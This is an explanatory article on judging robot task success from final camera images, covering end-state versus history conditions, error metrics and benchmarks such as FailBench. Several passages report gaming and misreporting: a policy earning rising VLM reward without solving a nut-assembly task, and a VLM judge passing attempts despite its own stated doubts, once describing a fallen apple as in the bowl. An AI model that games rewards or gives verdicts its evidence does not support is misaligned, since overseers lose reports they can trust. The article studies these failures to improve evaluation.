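# Judging robot tasks from the final image: what the end state shows and what it hides about the trajectory

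## How robot attempts are judged from images

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects, such as picking them up, placing them, opening them or inserting them. Deciding whether a robot's attempt at such a task worked is called success detection. Researchers increasingly use models that classify an attempt as a success or failure from camera images. The last image often matters most because many instructions describe the state objects should be in when the robot finishes. How much that image shows about success depends on what the task requires and what the camera captured.

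### From instruction to verdict

A mug is on a kitchen counter, and a robot is told to "put the mug in the cabinet". Moving an object from counter to cabinet is one of the 65 single-skill tasks in *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), which has 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens in simulation.

A learned controller, called a policy, takes the instruction and the current camera images and outputs the next movements of the robot's arm and gripper. An episode, which many papers call a "rollout", is one attempt, from the starting arrangement until the policy stops or time runs out. The trajectory is the sequence of physical states and actions in between, including what happens to the door, the mug and everything else on the counter as well as what the arm does. The end state is the arrangement of robot and objects when the episode stops, and the final image is a camera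 picture of it.

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes the end state from the final image. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, and the cameras produce an observation *O(s)*, with one image per viewpoint. The judge is a model that takes the observations and the instruction, but not the state itself, and returns success or failure. Different states can produce almost the same observation, so a mug standing on the shelf and a mug still wedged in the gripper may look alike from the front and get the same verdict.

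More cameras help when a single view hides part of the scene. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge three camera views of the last six frames, eighteen images in all, partly because one camera may not show that a gripper close to a mug has already let go. Camera setups vary more on real robots. In the test network that *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes, a cheap single-arm robot has one external camera and one on the wrist, while the larger Franka arm has two external cameras and one on the wrist.

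Task instructions also leave out details needed to judge success. Lyu and colleagues point out that an instruction to place an object inside a cabinet does not specify which part of the cabinet counts, how much tolerance to allow or what must support the object. People fill in these details without noticing, but anyone who automates the judgment has to specify them or rely on whatever criteria a model applies.

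### Four kinds of judge

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour and finds that a high score reveals less about the task when the verdict takes fewer resources to produce, comes earlier or is given more often. Four kinds of judge are relevant to the mug.

The oldest method is to have a person watch the attempt. Someone in the room sees the trajectory as well as the end state, and can walk round a cabinet that blocks the view. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, who ran 5,699 side-by-side comparisons of policies at 124 sites. In the part of the study with fixed tasks, operators could stop an episode that threatened to damage the robot or the objects, and it then counted as a failure. The people who labelled episodes for Lyu and colleagues saw only the instruction, the initial scene and the closing frames.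 When a second annotator relabelled 1,000 of these episodes, the two annotators agreed on 95.4% of them. Human judging also takes a lot of time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites a thorough comparison of a single policy with its rivals that took more than 2,500 episodes and over 100 hours of human work.

In simulation, a programmer can instead write a rule that reads the simulator state, which records the exact position of every object and every contact between them. The rule can test whether the mug's coordinates lie inside the cabinet. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) reports that in LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, a program checks the goal conditions after every control step and ends the episode as a success as soon as they are met, even if the policy has more actions queued. Such a rule needs no camera, so an obstructed view cannot affect its result. But it is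 unavailable outside simulation and tests only what the programmer wrote down. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may also rely on quantities the robot cannot observe.

A trained classifier can do the same for real robots. Zhou and colleagues collected about 1,000 images of success and failure states for a task, which took under ten minutes, and used them to fine-tune a small vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. For one task, they asked it, "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no". In their system, the policy acts for a fixed number of steps, the classifier labels the last state from its image, and a second policy resets the scene for the next attempt. One such station ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Its success rates correlated at 0.942 with those from evaluations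 run by people. But the classifier uses a single image, is trained for one scene, and relies on that scene having been reset properly. When the team reviewed 50 episodes of putting a toy eggplant in a sink, it found three failures recorded as successes and traced them to resets that had not worked.

The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose VLM whether the attempt succeeded. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a typical method. It gives the VLM the instruction and 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, and asks for a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Other VLM judges return a probability, as does the judge trained for robot videos in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026). A general-purpose VLM needs no new training data for the mug, but its verdict is based only on the images someone chose to send.

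### What people do with the verdicts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark, lists four uses for failure detection: ranking policies, filtering training data, rewarding a policy while it learns, and deciding whether the robot should try again.

Ranking policies is the most familiar use of these verdicts. A laboratory runs two policies on the same task many times and compares their success rates, or has people compare the policies in pairs. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) used pairwise comparisons by evaluators at seven institutions. Errors in the verdicts distort a ranking little if they affect all policies equally, but seriously if only one policy behaves in a way that misleads the judge.

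When the judge is used to filter recorded attempts, the next policy learns only from those that passed. A failure that the judge passes becomes an example to imitate, whereas a wrongly rejected success removes one example from the training data. When the judge is used to decide whether to retry, a false success leaves the mug on the counter because the robot stops, and a false failure may send the arm back to disturb a mug that was already in place.

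False successes do the most damage in rewards, because a reinforcement learning policy learns to repeat whatever earns reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a VLM to provide the reward on a simulated nut-assembly task. The VLM often classified an attempt as successful before the nut was in place. The reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task.

### Two kinds of error and how to count them

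A judge can accept a failure or reject a success. Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, counts both errors the same way and also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose the robot tries the mug task ten times and succeeds twice. A judge that always answers "failure" is right eight times out of ten, even though its verdicts don't distinguish successes from failures.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average of two shares, the successes that the judge accepts and the failures that it rejects:

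balanced accuracy = ½ × (accepted successes / all successes + rejected failures / all failures)

The judge that always answers "failure" gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.50, the same as a coin toss.

Many judges produce a score, and a person picks the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Say the two successful mug episodes score 0.90 and 0.75, two of the failures score 0.80 and 0.70, and the other six failures score below 0.50. The judge accepts both successes and two failures with the threshold at 0.50, but only one success with it at 0.85.

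| Judge | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Success rate it reports (true rate: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "failure" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Scores, threshold 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 40% |
| Scores, threshold 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Two successes and eight failures make sixteen pairs. The success at 0.90 scores higher than all eight failures and the one at 0.75 scores higher than seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Guessing gives 0.50 here too. *Foresight* (2026) also distinguishes between a measure that depends on the threshold and one that does not. The distinction matters for its results because the balanced accuracy it reports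 is the best over several thresholds. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, not that anyone has found it for a new kitchen.

The last column of the table shows how the judge can overstate a policy's success rate when successes are rare. At a threshold of 0.50, the judge has a respectable balanced accuracy but still doubles the apparent success rate, because failures are so common that even the modest share it mistakes for successes outnumber the real ones.

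Balanced accuracy also hides which way a judge leans. The VLM in *OSCAR* agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 real-robot clips, half of them successes. It accepted only about 10% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) the researchers tried a different VLM as a replacement for a simulator's rule, on 300 episodes. That one accepted 82% of the successes and 24% of the failures, with an AUROC of 0.85. Their balanced accuracies come out almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.79. The first would make a policy look worse than it is, and the second would be the more dangerous source of reward. (The episodes differ, so the numbers do not rank the two models.)

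### Success detection as a question about pictures

Before VLMs, a team that wanted to judge robot attempts automatically usually built a detector for its own task and camera. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) proposed a common format called SuccessVQA, after visual question answering. The model receives a short clip and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?", and it answers yes or no. They used this format for agents in a simulated house, a real robot arm handling gears, and videos people had filmed of their own daily chores.

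The team fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM, separately for each setting. For the gear tasks, they used 101,789 demonstrations in which people had marked the frames where each task was complete. On familiar camera views, a purpose-built image classifier did better, with balanced accuracies of 97% to 99% across six tasks. Flamingo reached 94% to 96% on inserting gears and 82% to 87% on removing them. When the team switched to a camera on the other side of the basket, the classifier fell to 53% on inserting the medium gear, barely above chance, while Flamingo's wide pretraining helped it stay at 90%.

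In one test, Du and colleagues used each detector to filter demonstrations and trained a policy on what was left. The policy was only slightly less successful with Flamingo as the filter than with the classifier, inserting the large gear in 30% of 100 episodes compared with 33%.

Du and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of task. Some tasks are complete when the world is in a certain state, such as a gear sitting on its peg. For these, they counted an episode as a success if the first clip showed the task undone and the last showed it done, and they ignored the clips in between. Other tasks require a behaviour that takes several frames to recognise, and for these they counted an episode as a success if any clip in it was judged successful. The first rule can miss something that goes wrong in the middle of an episode. Under the second, one clip wrongly judged successful is enough for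 the whole episode to count as a success.

None of this worked without fine-tuning at the time. Before fine-tuning, Flamingo was close to chance in the simulated house and scored exactly 50% on the chore videos. A year later Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned another open model, MiniGPT-4, on recordings from two robot datasets, Berkeley Bridge and Berkeley AUTOLab UR5. A handful of recordings from the target setting were enough to train an accurate detector, but training in one environment transferred poorly to the other. Changing the visual scene hurt performance more than rewording the instruction, which did little harm. Luo expected stronger general models to do better, and they have. Current general-purpose VLMs judge robot episodes with no special training, and in the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues all but the smallest beat purpose-built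 detectors.

### What a yes can mean

One of these models might look at the final image and answer that the mug task succeeded. The goal holds if the mug is resting on the shelf inside the cabinet when the episode stops. Even when it is, the image may not show it, because the gripper or the cabinet door can block the view. The robot may also have reached the goal in an unacceptable way. If it swept a glass off the counter while reaching for the mug, the episode is an unsafe success, meaning that it reaches the goal but breaks a safety requirement. If the camera points at the cabinet, the final image may be the same with or without the broken glass.

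## When a final image can settle the question

Whether the broken glass matters depends on the question. A little notation lets us state exactly which questions a final image can settle, and the lowest error rate across episodes that a judge can achieve from that image alone.

### Three kinds of condition

Here x_0 is the state of the world when the episode starts, x_T is the end state, and y is the correct verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure). Conditions differ in how much of the trajectory a person must know to work out y.

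- For an end-state condition, y = f(x_T). An example is "the can is on the plate".
- For a change condition, y = f(x_0, x_T). An example is "the heat is lower than before".
- For a history condition, y = f(x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, …, x_T), where each a is an action. An example is "nothing was knocked over".

Any condition that depends only on x_T is also a function of x_0 and x_T, so each kind includes the one above it. A condition takes its name from the smallest kind it fits. Mixing up the kinds leads to wrong verdicts. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a robot was told to lower the heat but turned it up, and a simulator rule still passed it because the knob ended in the low range.

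Ma, Lam and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between verbs in *Skill Generalization with Verbs*, where they wanted a robot to apply verbs to unfamiliar objects. The object's final state is enough to identify "open" and "close". Identifying "rotate" also requires the first state, because it depends on the difference between the initial and final angles. "Throw" and "toss" differ only in how the object and the arm move.

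Many tasks combine several kinds of condition, and a single condition on history makes the whole verdict depend on history. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, includes the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rings must end in the exact target arrangement and stay stable for a second, and every move must have been legal. An illegal move counts against the robot for the rest of the episode, even if the final arrangement is correct. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator to determine success and, only for tasks with requirements on the process, adds evaluators that track physical events and their order.

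### When the image is enough

The final image is o_T = h(x_T), where x_T is the end state and h represents the camera setup and whatever blocks its view. The judge is a function g that turns o_T into a verdict.

A final-image judge can be right about every episode only if all the episodes that occur and end in the same image also have the same correct verdict.

If two episodes end in the same image but have different correct verdicts, a function g that uses only the final image gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. If no such pair occurs, we can define g(o) as the verdict shared by all episodes ending in image o, and g is never wrong.

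The second line shows that a perfect judge exists whenever the condition holds, but any particular VLM may still misread a clear image.

*RoboCasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) uses the same idea to design kitchen tasks that test a robot's memory. By its criterion, a decision needs history if two possible histories lead to the same current observation but have no acceptable response in common. When the decision is a verdict, this means the acceptable response is "yes" after one history and "no" after the other, which is the case where the sufficiency condition fails.

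They treat the criterion as an idealisation, because two camera frames never match pixel for pixel. For a judge, two images count as the same if it cannot reliably tell them apart. Near-matches can be common. In *IntentVLA*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed the twelve simulated tasks of AliasBench to contain ambiguous moments. On average, 49.7% of a frame's five closest matches called for a different next move. A policy that saw only the current frame succeeded in 9.0% of episodes, compared with 45.8% for one that also used recent frames.

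### Hidden from the camera or gone from the world

Two episodes with different verdicts can share a final image for either of two reasons. The image may hide part of the end state, so that x_T and x_T′ differ but h(x_T) = h(x_T′). A better camera can fix this, because another angle or a sharper image changes h. Alternatively, the end state may keep no trace of the relevant history, so that x_T = x_T′ and only the trajectories differ. No camera can then distinguish the episodes from their final images, because h(x_T) = h(x_T′) for every h.

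Some tasks in *RoboCasa-Mem* depend on information that is still in the scene but invisible to an ordinary camera, and others on information that is no longer there. In one task, the robot puts sugar in one of two cups of coffee and later has to pick out the sweet one. In another, it fills a cup with hot or cold water and then presses a button to report which. The final image shows neither the dissolved sugar nor the temperature, but a sip or a thermometer would detect them. In a third task, the robot counts the drawers it checks while searching for a red cube, then presses a button that many times. Once the drawers are shut again, the kitchen is arranged the same way however many the robot opened, so no sensor pointed at it at that moment can recover the number.

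The water task gives a rough idea of how little the image helps. Chen and colleagues compared their own policy, which keeps written notes of what it has done, with π0.5, a widely used policy. Among episodes that reached the report, π0.5 reported the right temperature in 41%, no better than a coin toss, and the policy with notes did so in 90%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures mix forgetting with clumsy execution. They found a similar gap on a physical robot that had to move an object from a coloured container to a matching one behind the robot. The first container left the camera's view as the robot turned. π0.5 chose the right container in 2 of 10 attempts, and the policy with notes in 8.

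Whether something is hidden or lost depends partly on what counts as the state. In the physical world very little vanishes completely, and even a pressed button may carry a smudge. A simulator's state is a list of variables. If the simulator deleted the sugar cube once it dissolved and stored nothing in its place, the two cups would be identical in every variable, and the difference between them would be lost rather than hidden.

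It is more useful to add a variable that records information that would otherwise be lost. In the sugar task, either cup may get the sugar, so the evaluator records which one did when it happens and later checks whether the robot picks that cup. Monitors, the small state machines that record whether a rule was broken, apply the same idea to safety.

### The lowest possible error

When the sufficiency condition fails, the next thing to know is how many verdicts must be wrong. A judge gives the same answer to all episodes that end in the same image. The best it can do is to give the verdict that is right for most of them, which leaves it wrong about the rest:

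lowest possible error = sum over images o of P(o) × min(P(y = 1 | o), P(y = 0 | o))

Here P(o) is the share of episodes that end in image o, and P(y = 1 | o) is the share of those that succeeded. Choosing between the two verdicts at random doesn't help, because the resulting error rate lies between theirs. The sum is zero exactly when every image that occurs always has the same correct verdict. More training data, a better prompt or a larger model can bring a judge closer to this bound, but only more information or a different question can get it below.

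In an invented example, a robot attempts "put the can on the plate" in 100 episodes, with a fragile glass on the same table. The can ends on the plate in 60 of them. In 15 of those 60, the robot carries the can over the glass, which the laboratory's safety rule forbids. The glass stays intact each time, so the final images of those 15 episodes look like those of the other 45.

| Final image | Episodes | Completed | Completed safely | Fewest possible errors on completion | Fewest possible errors on safe completion |
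|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can on the plate | 60 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| Can elsewhere | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final image shows whether the task was completed, so a judge can get completion right in all 100 episodes. Safe completion also depends on the route. For a judge that sees only the final image, the lowest possible error is 0.60 × min(0.75, 0.25) + 0.40 × min(0, 1) = 0.15, or 15%. A judge reaches this by answering "yes" whenever the can is on the plate. It accepts all 45 safe completions and rejects 40 of the other 55 episodes, for a balanced accuracy of ½ × (45/45 + 40/55) = 86.4%, the highest any final-image judge can reach on these episodes.

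A balanced accuracy of 86.4% looks respectable and beats both VLM judges compared in the previous section, but this judge catches none of the 15 unsafe successes. Every failure it rejects is an episode in which the can missed the plate, and a judge of plain completion would have rejected those too. If the glass matters, it is useful to also report the share of unsafe successes that the judge caught.

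Suppose a monitor watches the arm and records one extra bit, 1 if the can passes over the glass and 0 if it doesn't. The 60 episodes with the can on the plate then split into 45 with a 0 and 15 with a 1. Each combination of image and bit has only one correct verdict, so the lowest possible error drops to zero. The judge doesn't need a video, but the monitor has to observe the trajectory, and its mistakes carry over to the judge. If the monitor missed 3 of the 15 crossings and raised no false alarms, a judge that relied on it would be wrong about 3 episodes in 100.

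### Why a new policy can make the image insufficient

Whether the sufficiency condition holds depends on the episodes that occur, as well as on the task and the camera. Suppose the robot with the can had a policy that always swung wide around the glass. The final image would then be enough to judge safe completion without error, even though it doesn't show the route, because every can on the plate would have got there safely.

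Now suppose someone retrains the policy for speed, and it cuts across the glass in 40 of the 60 completed episodes. The lowest possible error rises to 20%, and the judge can reach it only by rejecting all 100 episodes, because most cans on the plate now got there by the forbidden route. A judge that had learned from the cautious policy to accept any episode that ends with the can on the plate would be wrong 40 times.

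If every episode starts from the same arrangement x_0, a change condition reduces to an end-state condition, since only x_T varies. For example, a laboratory can judge "lower the heat" from a clear final picture of the knob if the knob always starts on its highest setting, but not if the starting position varies.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent audit of simulated benchmarks, found this happening with real policies. It examined the hand-written rules used to judge success from the simulator state. Such a rule, like a final image, captures only part of what happened. The rule for "shake bottle" passes an episode once the bottle is 3 cm off the table. That works for the scripted expert, which shakes the bottle after lifting it, but the rule also passes a robot that only lifts it.

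The rule for "click bell" had a subtler fault, which was that it accepted contacts the simulator reported across an air gap of up to 2 cm. Song and colleagues repaired the rule so that the gripper had to touch the bell, then rescored the same episodes. LingBot-VA kept all its successes, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and π0.5 kept no successes because its gripper always stopped above the bell. Across all 50 tasks in the benchmark, the repairs lowered no policy's success rate by more than four percentage points, so the average success rate would hardly have revealed the problem.

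This is more likely when the judge supplies the reward, because its verdicts then change the policy, as they did in the nut-assembly task. A judge that passed its tests on an earlier policy therefore needs to be tested again on episodes from the new one.

### What is true now and what happened

A person looking at an open door can say that it is open, but not who opened it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, build this distinction into a system that stands between a language-model agent and the devices it controls. The system, developed at Huawei, decides when the agent may repeat an action and when it may declare a task finished. It keeps apart two kinds of statement, or predicate. One concerns the current state, φ(x_t), such as "the door is open". The other concerns the execution history, ψ(h_t, i), such as "attempt i opened the door". (Here h_t is the history up to time t, not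 the camera.)

A door that is open in the final image may have been open before the robot touched it. The robot may also have opened a cabinet that later swung shut, so the attempt succeeded even though the cabinet is now closed. If the next step requires the cabinet to be open, the system can let the robot reopen it and treat this as a repair, without marking the original attempt as a failure.

The predicate a judge should assess depends on how its verdict will be used. A robot choosing its next step mostly needs φ, since how a door came to be open rarely affects what the robot should do next. A laboratory ranking policies needs ψ, because otherwise it will credit policies for doors that were already open.

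Li and colleagues also prove that missing evidence about the past can make it impossible for a robot to guarantee that it completes a task correctly. Suppose a robot tries to tip salt into a pot of soup, and the signal that would confirm it gets lost. The soup looks the same whether or not the salt went in. Their result means that no controller with only these observations can guarantee all three of the following at once: it never wrongly declares the task complete, it never salts the soup twice, and it eventually succeeds. Until it acts again, the controller has the same information in both cases, so it must make the same choice. Trying again may salt the soup twice, and never trying again may leave it unsalted. Choosing at random gives no guarantee either.

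They don't present this as a new principle, since engineers have long faced the same problem with calls to remote computers that may or may not have gone through. The solution is to find more evidence or withhold the verdict. Their system can return four findings: satisfied, unsatisfied, insufficient evidence and unknown. Missing evidence doesn't count as a failure, so it doesn't by itself allow another attempt.

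A judge of robot episodes could also abstain when the evidence is insufficient, but this can leave many episodes unjudged. In the example with the can, judging safe completion from the final image without guessing would mean abstaining on all 60 episodes in which the can reached the plate. The judge could assess only the 40 obvious failures.

The general form of the sufficiency condition comes from a theoretical analysis of which tasks people can specify from which records. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, start from a complete trace, which lists every state, action and observation. A task T is the set of traces that count as success. A "condenser" c reduces each trace to a smaller record, for example by keeping only the states or only the actions and observations. The task is well-posed under c if

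c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

We can check whether a record is enough to judge a task by reducing every successful trace to its record, then collecting all the traces that would produce any of those records. If any of the collected traces is a failure, no rule based only on the record can define the task. The test was formulated for infinite traces, but it also works for finite episodes. When the record is the final image, requiring that none of the collected traces be failures is the sufficiency condition.

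One of their examples is a robot in a corridor of ten cells. It can move left or right, has no sensor and may start in any cell. The task is to visit cell 1, at the far left. This is easy to define from the robot's positions, since cell 1 must appear somewhere in the list, but impossible to define from its actions alone, because the same actions can succeed from one starting cell and fail from another. For example, a robot that alternates between right and left has visited cell 1 if it starts there, but if it starts in cell 2, it only moves between cells 2 and 3.

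The set of episodes also matters in this example. If a robot always began by moving left nine times, it would reach cell 1 from any starting point, and its actions alone would prove success.

Sakçak and colleagues also show that a complete record of states isn't always enough. In another example, a robot has to work out which side of a building it is on. Its light sensor sometimes gives a clear reading and sometimes an ambiguous one, even in the same cell. The robot succeeds if it gets at least one clear reading, so two robots can follow the same path and only one of them succeed. Similarly, when a household robot is told to find out whether the milk is warm, success depends partly on what the robot learned, which an exact record of where every object was would not reveal.

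### Four awkward instructions

Ordinary instructions rarely make clear whether they require only an end state or also a change. "Close the door" may require only that the door end up closed, or that it go from open to closed. If the door is already closed, a robot that stands still meets the first condition but fails the second. Linguists have a reason to expect a change, because "telic" verbs have a built-in goal and reaching it brings a change of state, according to the survey *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (2022).

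If the door was already closed and the robot never moved, someone who just wants to keep the cold out won't care. Du and colleagues' rule for labelling episodes would fail the robot, because it required the task to be undone in the first clip and done in the last. *ADF-EA* would reject a repeated command to close a door it had already verified was closed. A final image can settle only whether the door is closed now. The simplest solution is to start every episode with the door open, so that a door closed at the end must have been closed during the episode.

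"Stir the soup" has no built-in end point. In *LabUtopia* (2025), a simulated laboratory, the robot stirs a beaker with a glass rod. To succeed, it has to put the rod in, stir continuously and lift the rod out without spilling, colliding with anything or leaving the set path. It finishes holding the rod above the beaker, roughly where the rod was just before it went in. A final image may therefore look much the same whether the robot stirred for a minute or not at all.

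Adding a few words can give a task an end point, because telicity depends on the whole clause, not just the verb. "Stir the soup until the lumps are gone" has an end point, and a good picture of the soup can show whether the robot reached it. But if some of the soups had no lumps to begin with, the picture won't show whether the robot stirred them.

"Wipe the table" can mean a motion or a result. *A Scalable Tool for Measuring Manner and Result Verbs* (2026) separates verbs for how someone acts, such as "sweep" and "smear", from verbs for the result, such as "clean" and "empty". People usually say "wipe" because they want a result, although it looks like a manner verb. If the point is the motion, the condition depends on history, and a clean table doesn't show whether it was met. If the point is a clean table, it is an end-state condition, and a sharp enough final image is sufficient to judge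 it. If the point is to remove a particular spill, it is a change condition, and the judge needs to know that the spill was there. The task in *LIBERO-Agent* is to wipe a spill, which at least makes clear what should be gone at the end.

"Press the button twice" is the clearest history condition of the four, because an ordinary spring-loaded button looks the same after the second press as after the first. *Remember Smarter* (2026) tests this with a physical robot that has to press a purple button twice, and any extra press counts as a failure. A harder version requires one press of a blue button, two of the purple and three of a pink one, in that order. *RMBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark, also includes button pressing among the tasks that require a robot to remember earlier events.

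If the button switches a lamp on and off, the final image shows something about how many times the robot pressed it. When the lamp starts off, one press leaves it on and two leave it off. For a policy that always presses once or twice, the image is enough to judge the result, and a dark lamp means success. But if the policy sometimes freezes and never presses the button, the lamp also ends up dark, so the image can't distinguish that failure from success.

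## End states that look right and are not

A final image may not show whether a peg is in the hole, because the gripper covers the hole or the peg stopped two millimetres short. The peg's position is part of the end state, so a better view or another sensor could still reveal it.

### How a picture hides a failure

The gripper often blocks the view because it is usually still beside the object at the end of a placement. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras on each attempt, and labelled every view by whether it showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the views gave only partial evidence or too little. They then tested whether models could tell if a task was advancing or slipping back from one second to the next, and nearly every model did worse on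 the poorer view of the same moments. For the five models that accept three cameras as separate inputs, results were better with a poor view plus the other two cameras than with a good view alone.

More views help only if the judge reconciles them. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a robot that tried to put a bunch of grapes in a box but never closed its jaws. In one camera view the grapes seem to be between the jaws, but the other two views show them still on the table. The VLM received all three views and answered "success".

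A single camera also loses depth. If a point lies X to the side of the lens, Y above it and Z in front of it, a simple camera with focal length f puts it at

image position = (f × X / Z, f × Y / Z)

Every point along a camera's line of sight lands on the same spot in the image. A gripper 90 cm from the camera can therefore overlap a cup 1 m away just as a gripper closed around the cup would, except that its outline looks about 11% larger. Shadows and a second camera off to the side help distinguish the two cases.

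Small gaps are hard to judge because they cover so few pixels. If the camera covers a metre of table in an image 512 pixels wide, each pixel spans about 2 mm, so a peg that stops 2 mm short differs from a seated peg by a single row of pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues estimate that the contact between jaws and object covers a few dozen pixels. Even a sharp close-up doesn't show force, so jaws resting against a cup look much like jaws gripping it.

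### When the camera takes the last picture

A still image shows where things are but not how they are moving. A can tilted on the rim of a plate may be rocking back onto it or rolling off, and the same image could show either. The verdict usually depends on the arrangement after everything has come to rest, so even a clear image can mislead if it is taken too early.

The rule for ending an episode affects how often the final image shows a state that doesn't last. LIBERO ends an episode as soon as the goal conditions hold, even if the object is still moving. The Tower of Hanoi task in *Embodied Playground* avoids most of these cases by requiring the rings to stay stable for a second. A laboratory with real robots can pause before taking the picture, or take two pictures a second apart and check that nothing moved. Either method adds time to every episode, and a one-second pause will still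 miss a drawer that slowly opens over ten seconds.

The final image can also be out of date. *RUIBench* (2026) tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on robot tasks. Its judge, GPT-6 Astra, receives the last images the agent got before declaring the task done, so it can't see anything that shifts afterwards. Robots can undo their own work, as in one recording from Liang and colleagues, where a robot putting books back knocked the whole shelf over at 19.6 seconds. Of nine models that scored this attempt as it went along, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

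### What FailBench found

FailBench, released in September 2026, is the broadest test of how judges handle such evidence. Navasardyan and colleagues gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation. They kept the sources' outcome labels, which mark 1,176 attempts as failures and 1,021 as successes. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. For the rest, someone either made a mistake on purpose or altered the record of a successful attempt, and a detector may learn to recognise traces of that procedure.

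The team tested 13 models: six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work and five trained specifically to detect failures. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. Results varied widely between sources. On a set of staged grasping and positioning errors, these two models scored 0.90 and 0.95. On contact-rich assembly, in which a person remotely guided an arm through tasks on a standard test board, no model exceeded 0.60, and the average was 0.52. A majority vote of the three strongest models didn't help with assembly, where it scored 0.55. Later runs with trimmed or partly blacked-out images reached at most 0.65.

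Poor visibility remained a problem even though most of the inputs were whole recordings. Twelve of the 14 sources, covering 1,958 of the 2,197 attempts, supplied video. The other two supplied only start and end frames, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.84 and 0.79 on them, both above its average. On the assembly tasks, it scored 0.60 with complete clips from two external cameras and one on the wrist. The tasks differ too much for these scores to be a fair comparison of stills and video. But if the last frame from a fixed camera doesn't show whether a peg is seated, the frames just before it seldom will either.

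When the evidence was unclear, Gemma-4-31B tended to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues read some of its written reasoning and found that it often mentioned the doubtful point, but the model passed the attempt anyway. In one episode, the reasoning left open whether a toy at the mouth of a drawer was inside or only at the opening. In another, an apple fell on the way to a bowl and appeared in no later frame, yet the reasoning described it as visible in the bowl. The model also tended to count partial progress as success, passing an attempt in which the robot carried a bolt to its hole but turned it only halfway.

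This reading was informal and covered a small share of one model's errors. The team counted only the length of the reasoning. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so its errors didn't come from reasoning too little about the hard cases.

Other judges make the opposite error and call successes failures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the purpose-built detectors, labeled all 30 failures in one balanced set as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy is 80.6%, but 79.7% of the episodes in that earlier test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as high. All five purpose-built detectors scored below the general models they were trained from, though two of the gaps were tiny.

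FailBench doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. *RUIBench* suggests that they do well when the outcome is visible. On 23 tasks whose outcome GPT-6 Astra could recognise from the last images, it confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. The researchers set aside six other tasks, including playing a tune and identifying an acid, because the outcome was hard to see in a final frame and the judge rejected many true completions. When the final image lacks the evidence a judge needs, a stronger model may therefore tend to answer "failure" where Gemma tended to answer "success".

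### Cropping to the part that matters

If the decisive region is a few dozen pixels in a wide shot, an obvious remedy is to send the judge only that region. Navasardyan and colleagues did this without training any model:

1. A VLM, the localizer, receives four frames spread over the episode and the instruction. It doesn't receive the outcome, so its answer can't leak the correct verdict.
2. The localizer returns one rectangle around the region that should settle whether the attempt worked.
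3. A program cuts every frame from the fixed cameras down to that rectangle. Frames from wrist cameras and other moving cameras stay whole, because the rectangle would cover something different in each frame.
4. The judge receives the trimmed recording with the same question and settings as before.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0015).

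| Source of the attempts | Full frames | Cropped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google robot in simulation | 0.693 | 0.800 | +10.7 |
| RoboArena policy comparisons | 0.740 | 0.810 | +7.0 |
| Several robots at three universities | 0.850 | 0.900 | +5.0 |
| Remote-controlled arms on seven rigs | 0.655 | 0.701 | +4.6 |
| UR5 arm, start and end frames only | 0.828 | 0.857 | +2.9 |
| Staged kitchen mistakes | 0.667 | 0.694 | +2.8 |
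| Contact-rich assembly | 0.567 | 0.591 | +2.3 |
| Low-cost arms, 12 tabletop tasks | 0.723 | 0.743 | +2.0 |
| Clips with quality scores | 0.840 | 0.860 | +2.0 |
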